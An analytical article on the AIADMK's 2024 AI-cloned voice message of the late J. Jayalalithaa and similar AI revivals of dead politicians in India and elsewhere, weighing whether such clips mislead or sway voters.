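# The AIADMK's AI-cloned voice of J. Jayalalithaa in the 2024 Indian election

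## The February 2024 message in Jayalalithaa's voice

On 24 February 2024 the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (AIADMK), a party in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released a short audio message in a cloned voice of J. Jayalalithaa, who had led both the party and the state and had died in December 2016. The party used the voice to ask listeners to back its general secretary, Edappadi K. Palaniswami, in the coming election to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's Parliament. The AIADMK won no seats. A voice clone is synthetic speech from a model fitted to recordings of one person, so that it produces new words in that person's voice. Many writers also call the recording a deepfake. Some keep that word for fakes meant to deceive, but Shukla and Schneier (2024), in *Indian election was awash in deepfakes*, use it for AI imitations of real people generally, including those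 authorised by a dead leader's own party.

### The parties and the succession

From 1967 until 2026, either the AIADMK or its older rival, the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), governed Tamil Nadu, apart from spells of direct rule from Delhi. M. Karunanidhi, a film screenwriter, led the DMK for almost half a century until his death in 2018, and his son M. K. Stalin leads it now. M. G. Ramachandran, a film star known as MGR, was Karunanidhi's ally until the two fell out in the 1970s and MGR founded the AIADMK. South First's *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma* (2025) likens their quarrel to the AIADMK's present one.

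Jayalalithaa also went from cinema into office. She acted in around 130 films, according to India TV. She joined MGR's party in 1982, became its propaganda secretary in 1983 and entered the upper house of Parliament in 1984. When MGR died in 1987, she fought his widow for control of the party and won. India TV lists three terms for her as chief minister, the head of the state government, ending in 2014. The list omits the few months she held the office in 2001 and her return in 2015, after a court overturned the corruption conviction that had forced her out. She won another election in 2016 and died in office that December.

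Her followers called her "Amma", mother, and her governments put the name on their welfare schemes. Oneindia's *J Jayalalithaa's 76th Birth Anniversary* mentions Amma canteens, Amma pharmacies and gold for the wedding pendants of poor brides. She was also "Puratchi Thalaivi", the revolutionary leader, and an "iron lady", according to Udayavani's *Jayalalithaa remembered on 76th birth anniversary* (2024). Scandal did no lasting damage to this image, though she spent a month in jail in 1996 after officers seized a large quantity of jewellery, clothing and shoes from her home. Politicians still claim her legacy ten years after her death. The New Indian Express' *On Jaya's death anniversary, AIADMK chief EPS vows to oust 'reels model'* (2026) reports that Palaniswami led the tributes at her memorial, and that the new chief minister, the actor Vijay of the rival Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK),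 has repeatedly tried to associate himself with the welfare legacy of the AIADMK's icons.

Jayalalithaa left no agreed successor. When the courts put her out of office in 2001 and 2014, O. Panneerselvam, a loyal minister, became chief minister and kept the seat for her. He took over again when she died, but V. K. Sasikala, her longtime companion and aide, took control of the party and pushed him aside. Sasikala then went to prison in February 2017 in the same corruption case that Jayalalithaa had faced. Palaniswami, who had been a minister in Jayalalithaa's cabinets, became chief minister with Sasikala's backing, soon broke with her, and made peace with Panneerselvam by agreeing to share the party leadership. The party lost the state to Stalin's DMK in 2021. The following year, Palaniswami's side abolished the joint leadership and expelled Panneerselvam, and Palaniswami became sole leader.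 *AIADMK Released AI Voice of Jayalalithaa Alleges Betrayal by BJP*, Republic World's report on the clip, recalled this sequence.

So by early 2024 Palaniswami had the organisation, and two people outside it could each say that Jayalalithaa had trusted them more. South First, writing in 2025, put the difficulty in one line: "EPS may control the party, but he needs Amma's voice to unify it." (EPS is how Tamil newspapers and his own party refer to Palaniswami.)

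### The release

Jayalalithaa would have turned 76 on 24 February 2024. The AIADMK's leaders gathered that day at the party headquarters on Lloyds Road in Chennai and garlanded the statues of MGR and Jayalalithaa. India TV reported that the clip followed the tributes. Deccan Chronicle's *AIADMK Launches LS Poll Campaign with AI-Generated Voice of Jayalalithaa* treated the event, with reporters in the room to hear the recording, as the formal start of the party's Lok Sabha campaign. Palaniswami also unveiled the election slogan at the event, "Tamilar Urimai Meetpom, Tamil Nadu Kappoom", roughly "Let us win back the rights of Tamils and save Tamil Nadu".

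The party also posted the clip on its official X account. *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* (Shukla, 2024) gives its length as about a minute. Editorji's *AIADMK releases AI-generated voice of late Tamil Nadu CM Jayalalithaa* (2024) dates the release to 23 February, but the same sentence places it on Jayalalithaa's birthday, which is the 24th. The other outlets that date the release give the 24th, and the X post that Shukla and Schneier link to confirms this. X encodes the posting time in each post's identification number, and this one works out to about 12:15 p.m. Indian time on 24 February.

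### The script

Oneindia and Editorji published nearly identical English translations of what looks like most of the Tamil message. The wording below is a translator's.

The script opens with a greeting, "Hello. I'm your J Jayalalithaa speaking", followed by thanks to "this technology" for the chance to speak. The second sentence serves as a disclosure that the audio is synthetic, and because it is part of the recording, listeners still hear it if someone forwards the clip without a caption. The disclosure is weak, though, because the English versions do not contain the words "artificial intelligence" and the line relies on listeners knowing that Jayalalithaa is dead, as those in Tamil Nadu probably do.

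The voice then says that the party has seen ups and downs, and that it ran many welfare schemes for women, students and others "when we were in power". Much of that record was Jayalalithaa's, but the AIADMK stayed in office for more than four years after her death, so some of it belongs to Palaniswami's government. The past tense also reflects the party's 2021 defeat, which she did not live to see.

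The two attacks that follow concern only the period after her death. One is on Stalin's state government, which took office in May 2021 and is called "corrupt and useless" in the English text. Jayalalithaa said such things about the DMK throughout her career, so the line is in character, but she could not have held any opinion of these ministers' conduct in these posts. This line spread most widely, and the news agency AFP built its account of the clip around it in a report that The Star ran as *Ghost in the machine*.

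The other attack accuses the Union (national) government of betraying "us". Republic World took this to mean Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Jayalalithaa's own record gives little indication of whether she would have made this charge. She took the AIADMK into a BJP-led coalition in 1998, brought that coalition down a year later, and fought Modi's party at the polls in 2014. The charge does match the AIADMK's position in spring 2024. The party had left the BJP's alliance only in September 2023, and reporters at the launch were still asking Palaniswami about secret pacts and future partners. By June 2025, when South First published its article, the AIADMK and the BJP were allies again, so a message recorded then would presumably have been different.

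The voice then asks, as a birthday request, for the party's "people government" to return. This is a slightly odd request in a Lok Sabha campaign, since a national election cannot change a state's government and Tamil Nadu's next state election was not due until 2026. In a post on X that day, translated by India TV, Palaniswami promised Jayalalithaa a victory in the parliamentary election and added that 2026 would also be the AIADMK's year.

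In the appeal for Palaniswami, the cloned voice asks the cadres, the party's active rank and file, to follow Jayalalithaa's path and strengthen the hands of "brother" Palaniswami. Of everything in the message, this appeal seems the furthest from anything she is known to have said.

Of everything in the message, the line backing Palaniswami is the furthest from anything she is known to have said. She never publicly named him as her heir, and the man who twice stood in for her as chief minister was Panneerselvam, whom Palaniswami had since expelled from the party. The other lines update her old quarrels, but this one takes a side in a fight that began because she had died.

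Reporters identified only one part of the message as Jayalalithaa's own, the catchphrase "Makkalal naan, makkalukkagave naan", which Deccan Herald (2024) translates as "I am because of the people, I am for the people".

Accounts differ on whom the party was addressing. Oneindia and India TV describe a message to party members, while Deccan Herald and Deccan Chronicle describe an appeal to the public. Index on Censorship's *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India* (2024) describes the message as aimed at young members, though its English text does not single them out. The wording best fits an address to party members, which the press and X carried to everyone else.

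### Making the voice

To clone a voice, the maker gathers recordings of the person, cuts out music, applause and other speakers, and usually pairs the sound with a transcript. A politician with decades of speeches leaves plenty of material, but voices age, so the maker has to choose which years to imitate. According to *Deepfakes dominate as India's election season unfolds*, the Chennai firm Muonium used Karunanidhi's speeches from the 1990s to train the voice model for the AI Karunanidhi that the DMK's youth wing had seen a month earlier. Hobbyists can now do the first steps at home. In *MGR via ElevenLabs* (2026), whose title refers to a company that sells voice cloning, a blogger records a few lines spoken in MGR's voice in a recent film and has Google's Gemini model transcribe the Tamil. The blogger could not tell whether the film's MGR was AI or a human mimic.

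The next step is to fit a speech model to the voice. The model has already learned from many speakers how written words correspond to sounds. The maker can train it further on the one person's recordings, or give it a short sample, which it converts into a set of numbers that describe the voice and guide the speech it generates. Further training needs more material than the sample method, which can work from very little.

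Then somebody writes a script. An AI strategist in Bengaluru, whom South First calls by the pseudonym Shantanu, said his team studies a leader's history, speeches and catchphrases and combines them with the client's message. The Jayalalithaa script fits this pattern, combining a familiar slogan and a familiar enemy with a new request. The model turns the text into audio, or an actor performs the script and a conversion model replaces the actor's voice with the target's. The second method keeps the actor's rhythm and emphasis, which helps with oratory. Finally, the maker generates several takes, fixes mispronounced names, adjusts the pauses and perhaps adds music.

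The recordings therefore supply the sound of the person and the client supplies the opinions.

Who did this work for the AIADMK is not on record. Deccan Chronicle, Deccan Herald, India TV, Oneindia, Republic World and Editorji all covered the launch without naming a maker or a tool. Later sources offer candidates, none of them firm:

- The AI Incident Database lists Muonium and The Indian Deepfaker, a business in Rajasthan, as alleged developers, but in a single entry that covers Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa together.
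- South First mentions "Jayalalithaa's voice" in a passage about Muonium's founder, Senthil Nayagam, without crediting him with it. Shukla interviewed both Nayagam and the head of The Indian Deepfaker, described the clip in the same article, and credited neither.
- Outlook India's *The rise of AI deception in elections* reports that IndiaSpeaks Research Lab, a firm in the Tamil city of Madurai, "recently resurrected" Jayalalithaa, but as a video avatar. The birthday message was audio.

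### The phone calls

The only report of a second use of her voice also involves IndiaSpeaks. Techdirt's *Dead Politicians Hit The Campaign Trail For India's Billion-Voter Election* quotes a May 2024 Wired report that the company had called Tamil Nadu voters in Jayalalithaa's voice to endorse a candidate. The company had permission from her party but not from her family.

Later in the same sentence, Wired says that the company "deployed 250,000 personalized AI calls in the voice of a former chief minister". This seems to refer to someone other than Jayalalithaa, because Wired had just named her and left the former chief minister unnamed. She had also held that office, so the wording is ambiguous, and the figure can't safely be applied to her calls. The passage gives no other count of them, and it doesn't identify the candidate, give the dates, or indicate whether the calls disclosed that the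 voice was synthetic.

That last gap matters more for a call than for the birthday clip, because a voter who answers the phone lacks the context that journalists had at the headquarters, where they heard the recording as a novelty and reported it as one. Such calls were common that year. The BBC's *AI and deepfakes blur reality in India elections* lists automated calls in candidates' voices among the AI material flooding the campaign. A provider who had offered such a service to a party in Rajasthan told Outlook India that personalised calls cost about two rupees each (a little over two US cents) in a batch of 10,000. IndiaSpeaks's chief executive, Sasidharan Ayyavu, told the magazine that a leader's voice adds a deep emotional connection and that automated calls had brought impressive results in Tamil Nadu and the north. Ayyavu sells the calls, and the article gives no figures to support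 his claim.

### First reactions

There is little evidence of how people in Tamil Nadu received the message. India Today NE's *AIADMK releases AI-Generated voice of Jayalalithaa, seeks support for EPS* (2024) called the release "unprecedented", though the AI Karunanidhi had already appeared in January. It also said the release had stirred "both awe and controversy", but quoted nobody who felt either. Deccan Chronicle's report on the launch included no questions to Palaniswami about the voice. The questions it printed were about whom the party would back for prime minister, whether it had a secret understanding with the DMK, and who its allies would be.

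The BJP's state president, K. Annamalai, posted about Jayalalithaa that day. The post, which India TV quotes, praised her welfare programmes but did not mention the recording. The launch-day coverage includes no response to the clip from the DMK, which the script had called corrupt, or from Panneerselvam or Sasikala, whose claims to Jayalalithaa's legacy it undercut. The coverage also does not feature her niece J. Deepa, one of her legal heirs, or any of the ordinary cadres the message was for.

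Commentators further away said more, and they disagreed. AFP reported in April that "ghost appearances" had become a popular way to campaign in the state. Index on Censorship, a free-expression group, placed AI recreations of dead politicians among "the most disturbing content" of the election. Shukla and Schneier counted the clip among uses of AI that were mostly constructive. All three were writing about a wider class of material that included Jayalalithaa's minute of audio, and none reported how many people had listened to it.

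## Other dead politicians made to speak by AI

By the time the AIADMK played Jayalalithaa's voice at its headquarters, supporters of the rival DMK had already used AI to present their own dead leader, M. Karunanidhi, to the public three times. Al Jazeera's *How AI is resurrecting dead Indian politicians as election looms* (2024) places his first AI appearance at a local media event in September 2023. The News Minute's *Kanniyakumari Congress candidate has his deceased father's deepfake campaigning for him* places it in the same month, during celebrations of his centenary. Both may describe the same event, since the DMK marked the centenary all that year. Neither outlet quotes the speech.

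### Karunanidhi in the DMK's campaign

Reporters closely covered the next two appearances, which came within three days of each other. On 21 January 2024 the DMK's youth wing held its second annual conference in Salem and used it to launch the party's Lok Sabha campaign. Al Jazeera puts the crowd at 500,000 but gives no source for the figure. Living speakers attacked the BJP for weakening the powers of the states, and the organisers screened a three-minute video, set to stirring music, in which an AI-generated Karunanidhi made the same complaint. He said that states had lost many hard-won rights in ten years of BJP rule and that young cadres should fight for a democratic future. According to The Nation Thailand's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease* (2024), the audience applauded most when he scolded Modi's government for "robbing the state" of its share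 of funds. The scriptwriters stayed close to Karunanidhi's known views. He had argued for state autonomy since his first years as chief minister, although he lived through only the first four of those ten years of BJP rule.

On 23 January T. R. Baalu, an 82-year-old DMK veteran, launched his autobiography, and an AI-generated Karunanidhi appeared on a large screen in his usual dark glasses, white shirt and yellow shawl to congratulate him. Much of the eight-minute speech was about Stalin. It covered student debt relief, cash for the poor, policies for women and new investment, and praised Stalin for running towards "panicked voices" during the Covid pandemic. Karunanidhi had died more than a year before the pandemic began, so he could not have judged his son's handling of it. His general opinion of Stalin is much clearer than Jayalalithaa's of Palaniswami, since he made Stalin his deputy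 chief minister in 2009 and later spoke of him in public as his heir.

Senthil Nayagam, whose firm Muonium made the Baalu video, told Al Jazeera that the firm worked from publicly available recordings and aimed for the Karunanidhi of the 1990s, well before his voice turned coarse and his body frail. Local DMK cadres supplied the script, and party personnel vetted it. The voice came out well, but the lips didn't match the words. Nayagam blamed a shortage of good footage, which had forced the firm to use whatever it could find on the internet. The Salem video looked better but still had errors around the mouth, a problem that an audio clip like Jayalalithaa's avoids.

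It is less certain who made the Salem video. The DMK's spokesman, Dharanidharan Selvam, told Al Jazeera that the party's digital media wing made it, while *Deepfakes dominate as India's election season unfolds* credits Muonium with the voice model. Both accounts would be true if the wing hired the firm.

Al Jazeera reports that both January videos were clearly labelled as AI-generated. Several Tamil news channels broadcast the second, the Baalu video, live. Frieda Devadasan, a 56-year-old housekeeper, watched it on the television in the break room of a Chennai mall and thought it was an old recording. She learned only days later that it was computer-generated. "I was fooled!" she told the reporter, apparently more thrilled than embarrassed. It is unknown whether she could see the label on that screen.

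Selvam told The Nation Thailand that AI videos and voices had novelty value and that the party wanted to use them "as entertainment to draw crowds". Nayagam made the same point to AFP, in a report carried by The Star, saying that rallies are hard and expensive to fill and that voters expect a spectacle, and asking "how many times can you do a laser or drone show?" Nayagam estimated that a visual-effects artist would once have needed three days to make such a video, and AI had cut that to a fraction. Nayagam also gave Al Jazeera a reason unrelated to entertainment, which was that a party can attribute statements to a particular person, whose name gives them "more value".

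Tamil Nadu was a good market for Muonium's recreations of dead politicians because, according to Nayagam, the big leaders of every party there were dead. The firm had first tried to sell its work to the Tamil film industry. Political enquiries picked up in September 2023, after Nayagam posted a clip of Modi's monthly radio address with the prime minister's voice cloned in eight languages. Low-level functionaries from several parties got in touch about reviving leaders. Sumanth Raman, a political commentator in Chennai, agreed that the dead leaders were more popular than the living ones, but he called the AI Karunanidhi "pretty ordinary as an effort" and said party men "lapped it up" because they belonged to the party.

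The DMK showed a video of Karunanidhi, which South First attributes to Muonium, at the party's 75th-anniversary function in Chennai on 17 September 2024. This time the organisers used augmented reality, which adds a digital figure to a view of a real place. According to The Federal's *AI-driven political campaigns heat up Tamil Nadu 2026 election battle*, they left an empty chair beside Stalin's, and for one minute the screen showed Karunanidhi sitting in it. The Hindu's *Augmented reality, AI bring late Karunanidhi alive on stage* reports that the cadres cheered at his customary greeting, which addressed them as brethren dearer to him than his own life. The digital Karunanidhi then called Stalin "India's role-model Chief Minister" and praised his 55 years of party work. The Lok Sabha election was over and the next state election was 19 months away, so the party was using a voice from its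 founder's generation to tell its own members that the succession had gone well, rather than to ask for votes.

### Fathers and sons in 2024

In April 2024 Vijay Vasanth's own campaign team used an AI-generated video of his dead father, H. Vasanthakumar. Vasanthakumar, a businessman and Congress politician, had represented Kanniyakumari, at the southern tip of Tamil Nadu, until he died of Covid-19 in August 2020. Vasanth won the by-election that followed and was defending the seat. In the video Vasanthakumar wears a shawl in the Congress colours and says that he has "departed physically" but remains with the people emotionally. He regrets that he could not raise every family's standard of living, and calls his son his heir and "another opportunity for me" to fulfil his goals.

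*Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election*, a Reuters report by Kalra, Vengattil and Pandya, establishes that Vijay Vasanth's team made the video of his father, H Vasanthakumar, because Vasanth's spokesperson told the reporters so. It is less clear whether the campaign also posted it. The spokesperson said, in effect, only that people could find it on social media, and did not name an account. Index on Censorship reports that it appeared on Instagram four days before voting began, but doesn't name an account either. The Quint's *This Video of H Vasanthakumar Campaiging For His Son is a Deepfake* states that the candidate used the video in his campaign, but its only evidence for his team's involvement is the Reuters interview. The campaign probably did release the video, since a team that makes an appeal for votes presumably wants voters to see it. There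 may also have been more than one version, since Reuters gives the length as two minutes and The News Minute as slightly over one.

None of these reports mentions an AI label. Anybody who listens to the end can tell that the speech isn't a real recording, because the speaker refers to his own death. The Quint still fact-checked the clip with two detection tools, and both flagged it as AI-generated.

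A similar endorsement circulated in the neighbouring state of Andhra Pradesh. Y. S. Rajasekhara Reddy, a Congress chief minister who died in 2009, appeared in a video backing his son Jagan Mohan Reddy, who was chief minister in 2024. Outlook India's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections* (2024) reports that The Indian Deepfaker made the video and that it spread widely on WhatsApp, though nobody posted it officially. The politics resemble Jayalalithaa's case more than Vasanthakumar's. Jagan had left his father's party to found his own, and in 2024 his sister was leading the Congress in the state against him, so the video showed their father supporting one of his children against the other.

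The News Minute describes a smaller example from Kerala. In a 28-second Instagram story, E. K. Nayanar, a late communist leader, appeared to ask voters in his own voice to support V. Joy, the candidate of the state's left-wing alliance.

### Rivals take up the practice

In the earlier cases, each AI-generated leader supported his own party or his own son. In September 2025, Vijay's TVK used the founder of a rival party, the DMK. The film star had founded the TVK only in February 2024, so it had no dead leaders of its own. It released a video of two minutes and 32 seconds in which an AI-generated C. N. Annadurai attacked the DMK and endorsed Vijay. Annadurai had founded the DMK in 1949, brought it to power in 1967 and died in office in 1969.

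NDTV's *DMK's Annadurai 'Endorses' Vijay In AI Video, DMK Says 'Cheap Tactic'* quotes the script at length. The AI Annadurai tells Vijay that the young people who stood with him in 1967 "are behind you" today, and praises him for taking the social reformer E. V. Ramasamy, known as Periyar, as his guide to policy. He recalls his opposition to the imposition of Hindi and criticises the sale of liquor. The real Annadurai opposed Hindi imposition, and his government enforced prohibition. The AI Annadurai then says that those who went on ruling with his name and picture worked for "their sons' upliftment". This is a criticism of Stalin, whose son Udhayanidhi is also a politician, and it seems to be a criticism of Karunanidhi, who succeeded Annadurai. The DMK had itself recreated Karunanidhi with AI at least four times by then.

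The endorsement has even less basis than the one in Jayalalithaa's voice, because she knew Palaniswami, while Annadurai died five years before Vijay was born.

The DMK's spokesman A. Saravanan called the video a deepfake and "a cheap tactic for political gain". He said AI for social good was fine, but misusing it for politics was not. This is hard to reconcile with the DMK's own use of an AI Karunanidhi to open a national election campaign. A consistent objection would have to be about who was using Annadurai and against whom, not about AI in politics. Within two days, The Federal reports, the DMK's IT wing had produced an AI video in which the voice of Stalin, the party's living leader, praised Periyar's ideals, and Stalin shared it himself.

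The Federal's *Vijay's TVK releases AI-generated video targeting DMK, Stalin* called the revival of a figure like Annadurai "a new frontier in Tamil Nadu politics". The technique had been in use there for about two years, but the phrase reasonably describes turning a founder against his own party. The script left out another possible target, the AIADMK, which is also named after Annadurai (the second A stands for "Anna"). NDTV reports speculation that Vijay was keeping open the chance of an alliance.

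The makers expected the state election of April 2026 to bring a boom. Shantanu, the pseudonymous strategist in Bengaluru, told South First in 2025 that he expected even more orders than in the Lok Sabha campaign, and the founder of another AI firm told the magazine, "We are weaponising nostalgia." Accounts of the campaign show little sign of this. The Federal's overview, published before the vote, describes DMK and TVK teams producing short AI videos and memes almost daily, but the only dead leaders it mentions speaking are Annadurai, in the 2025 video, and Karunanidhi, at the 2024 anniversary. The newer material it describes used living or invented people. A DMK video showed Palaniswami wanting to be the BJP's "slave". The AIADMK answered with AI scenes of violence against women and young people, to attack Stalin's record on law and order, and the Congress created a young woman called Rakkamma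 who criticised the BJP in daily clips. AI versions of dead leaders may have appeared in the last weeks before polling, after The Federal's account, or in WhatsApp groups that reporters did not see.

AI images of Karunanidhi that his party had not chosen circulated around the election. In June 2026 M. Veerapandian, who leads the Communist Party of India in the state, condemned obscene AI images of Karunanidhi, Vijay and other leaders, according to the Tamil newspaper Maalai Malar. The images were insulting but did not attribute any political message to Karunanidhi.

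By October the AIADMK was itself objecting to an AI portrayal of its founder, M. G. Ramachandran (MGR). R. B. Udhayakumar, a former AIADMK minister, criticised a new AI video that showed MGR talking with Vijay, now chief minister. The Tamil newspaper Dinamani put his question in its headline: "What is the connection between MGR and Vijay?" The two had almost no connection in life, as MGR died when Vijay was thirteen. But Vijay had often invoked both MGR and Annadurai, predicting that 2026 would repeat their victories of 1977 and 1967. It is unclear who made the video. It would suit Vijay's party, the TVK, but a fan with a laptop could have made it, and Udhayakumar's objection alone is not evidence that the party was responsible.

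### Suharto and Imran Khan

Two weeks before the Salem conference, Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of Indonesia's Golkar party, posted an AI-generated video of Suharto, the general who ruled the country for 32 years and died in 2008. "I am President Suharto," the figure said, and invited Indonesians to elect Golkar's candidates in the February 2024 legislative elections. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* and Chen's CNN report, *AI 'resurrects' long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering*, both say Aksa posted it. BenarNews cites an Indonesian news report that the party made the video, and Chen also attributes it to Golkar. It ran for three minutes and drew more than 4.7 million views on X.

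Golkar had been Suharto's political vehicle, so a party was again using a figure from its own past. Aksa defended the choice by saying that he was proud of Suharto and that Indonesians should remember his services. But Suharto came to power amid an anti-communist purge that killed between 200,000 and 800,000 people, by historians' estimates, and Golkar was backing his former son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, for president. One critic on X accused the party of reviving dead dictators "to fool and scare us into votes". Anton Pratama, a retired officer who grew up under Suharto, told Chen he worried that Suharto's ideology was becoming popular again, not that people would believe the general was alive. Admirers of Jayalalithaa or Karunanidhi might not see the parallel, but labelling the clone as AI-generated would not address Pratama's objection.

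Unlike the dead politicians in this section, Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, could contribute to the speech made in his cloned voice. He had been in jail since August 2023, and the authorities had barred his party, the Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), from holding rallies. That December, the PTI closed a five-hour online rally with the speech. The party said Khan had sent out a shorthand script, which his lawyers expanded before a voice-cloning tool read it. According to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023), the party labelled the message an "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes".

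Like the AIADMK's script two months later, Khan's opened by acknowledging the novelty, in his case with praise for the social media team. The two cases were otherwise mostly different. Khan was alive, had supplied the ideas and could later complain about the result, although his lawyers filled out the wording and the public had only the party's word for how closely they followed him. The label also identified the source of the words, which neither the AI labels on Karunanidhi's videos nor the thanks to technology in Jayalalithaa's script did. Although Khan was alive to object, Outlook India reports that fake videos also circulated in which PTI leaders, including Khan, appeared to announce a boycott of the election.

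In 2024, the Communist Party of India (Marxist) released an AI video of Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, an 80-year-old former chief minister of West Bengal who was too ill to appear in public, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* (2024).

The table sets the main cases beside Jayalalithaa's. Khan is the only one in it who was alive at the time.

| Leader | Date | Who released it | Own side or rival | Format | AI label |
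|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M. Karunanidhi | September 2023 | Unclear; shown at a media event | Own | Video | Unclear |
| Imran Khan (living) | December 2023 | PTI | Own | Audio | Yes |
| Suharto | January 2024 | Golkar's deputy chairman | Own | Video | Unclear |
| M. Karunanidhi | January 2024 | DMK youth wing; Baalu's team | Own | Video | Yes, on both |
| J. Jayalalithaa | February 2024 | AIADMK | Own | Audio | Indirect, in the script |
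| H. Vasanthakumar | April 2024 | Probably his son's campaign, which made it | Own | Video | Unclear; the script mentions his death |
| M. Karunanidhi | September 2024 | DMK | Own | Video | Unclear |
| C. N. Annadurai | September 2025 | TVK | Rival | Video | Unclear |
| M. G. Ramachandran | October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear; the AIADMK's Udhayakumar objected | Video | Unclear |

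## Whether such messages mislead or sway voters

People who make these messages deny that they are deceptive, because everyone in Tamil Nadu knows that Jayalalithaa and Karunanidhi are dead. Shantanu, the pseudonymous strategist in Bengaluru, told South First that "no one here is trying to bluff the public" into thinking a leader has come back to life. Shantanu argued that party speakers have long told crowds what a dead leader "would have wanted", and that a video of the leader saying it makes the same claim in a newer form.

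In a statement to the technology site Rest of World, reprinted by Techdirt, DMK spokesman Dharanidharan said the party wanted its AI Karunanidhi to energize party workers, excite older voters who already followed him, spread his ideals among younger people who had seen little of him, and entertain. None of these aims requires viewers to mistake the video for real footage.

Voice cloning is also cheap. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded The Indian Deepfaker, charged 60,000 rupees ($720) for a voice clone, according to Wired's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024). The Star reports that he would send the finished product to as many as 400,000 people on WhatsApp for another 100,000 rupees. The low price gives a party good reason to prefer a clone to a rally, but it has no bearing on whether the clone is misleading.

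Shukla and Schneier argued in June 2024, just after the votes were counted, that AI had been a net gain for Indian democracy because the campaigns used it mostly to connect with voters. They discussed Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa under the heading "Deepfakes without the deception". But most of the benefits they describe come from translating living politicians' speeches and from personalised contact that might one day become a dialogue. A dead leader offers little of either, and voters can't put their demands to Jayalalithaa or hold her to a promise. They also call the parties' spending on authorised AI content "largely successful" but give no measure of success.

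Fact-checkers' records support the narrower point that hostile fakes were rarer than people had feared. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM told New Lines Magazine that only 12 of its 258 checks between March and May 2024 concerned AI-generated images and videos. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that deceptive examples were only a fraction of the political deepfakes circulating online. These counts are of little use in judging the Jayalalithaa clip, because fact-checkers mostly examine material of doubtful origin, and the AIADMK posted this clip under its own name.

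Not everyone finds continuity with older campaigning reassuring. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Escalation of Political Manipulation in South Asia* (2025), the Center for the Study of Organized Hate agrees that AI mostly intensifies familiar methods, but it is referring to propaganda. Shantanu's defence works only if the old habit of speaking for the dead was harmless.

Critics object to the practice for different reasons. Amber Sinha of the Mozilla Foundation told Al Jazeera that a party borrows a dead person's popularity when it prints an old photograph, but that synthetic audio or video also attributes opinions to that person. The political scientist Sandeep Shastri told South First that parties decide on a line and then manufacture "emotional legitimacy" for it with a synthetic voice or image. Speaking about authorised deepfakes in general, Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights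 group Witness, told Wired that "delightingly deceiving voters doesn't excuse the deception".

The two sides are partly addressing different problems. A listener might be wrong about who is speaking, wrong about what the leader believed, or moved by the voice without being wrong about anything. Shantanu's defence deals only with mistakes about the speaker, while Sinha is worried about mistakes about the leader's opinions. Shastri's complaint would apply even if the listener made no mistake. The line in which Jayalalithaa's voice asks the cadres to back Palaniswami is a good test because it raises all three problems.

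### Mistakes about the speaker

A listener who knows that Jayalalithaa is dead won't think she is speaking now, but could still mistake the clip for an old recording. Frieda Devadasan, the Chennai housekeeper, made that mistake with the AI Karunanidhi.

The voice's thanks to technology is one clue that the clip is new. The attack on the DMK government is a poor clue, since it could pass for something from 2010. The appeal for Palaniswami has the least basis in her life and is the most likely to reveal the fake, at least to someone who follows the party, because he did not lead it in her lifetime.

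A phone call is riskier. Wired reports that during the 2023 state elections, voters came to party offices delighted that a candidate had called them, unaware that they had heard an AI. That story seems to come from the company that made the calls, and those candidates were alive. People who later got calls in Jayalalithaa's voice could hardly have believed that she was calling them, but they could have supposed that she had recorded an endorsement before she died, particularly if the candidate was already in politics then. Gregory's objection applies directly to any call that left this impression.

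Jadoun, whose business depends on these products, told AFP that a "big part of the country" understood little about the technology and that many people believed AI material was true. His claim is more believable because he had no commercial reason to make it, but it is still only his impression.

### Mistakes about what Jayalalithaa believed

A listener who knows that the voice is synthetic may still come away thinking that Jayalalithaa favoured Palaniswami, or would have.

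If Palaniswami had told a rally that Amma would have wanted him to lead, the audience would have known who was making the claim and what he stood to gain. A supporter of Panneerselvam could have answered that she twice left the chief ministership with him. In the clip, the same claim comes in the first person and in her voice, and nothing in the sentence reminds the listener that Palaniswami's party wrote it. A careful listener can still understand it as "the AIADMK says she would support its leader", and for that listener Shantanu is right that little has changed, because the clip is only as credible as the party's word. Panneerselvam could have bought an equally convincing clip for 60,000 rupees, and his record gave him a better claim to her support.

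This suggests that the script matters more than the technology. The AI version of Karunanidhi largely kept to his known views, so a viewer who believed those views were his would mostly have been right. Sinha's distinction between photographs and speeches is therefore a matter of degree. A poster that puts Jayalalithaa's face beside Palaniswami's also hints at her approval, though it can't give reasons, ask for anything or accuse the Union government of betrayal, as a speech can.

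Dharanidharan's hope of introducing dead leaders to the young looks weakest here. Somebody who turned 18 in the month of the AIADMK's release was ten or eleven when Jayalalithaa died. Young listeners have the fewest memories to check a script against, and they would have learned the party's spring 2024 position on the BJP from this one as if it were hers. Shastri expects nostalgia to work less well on people under 30. That may limit how much the voice sways them, but it won't help them tell her opinions from her party's.

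### Influence without a mistake

A party worker may be moved by Jayalalithaa's voice and canvass harder for Palaniswami even while knowing that the voice is a clone, that a party writer supplied the words and that she never named an heir. Senthil Nayagam of Muonium described this effect approvingly to South First, saying that when people hear the late MGR's voice, nostalgia makes them forget their problems for a while and remember the good times.

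Gregory's argument does not apply here, because nobody has deceived the party's workers. Shastri's does, though it needs to be developed further. Parties have always appealed to people's feelings for the dead, and nobody called it manipulation when the AIADMK's leaders garlanded Jayalalithaa's statue on the same day. But a statue leaves her followers free to decide what loyalty to her requires, while the cloned voice tells them that it requires loyalty to Palaniswami. Party workers who already regarded him as her rightful successor have no complaint, but those who had sided with Panneerselvam might reasonably resent the party for using their affection for her against their considered judgement about who should succeed her.

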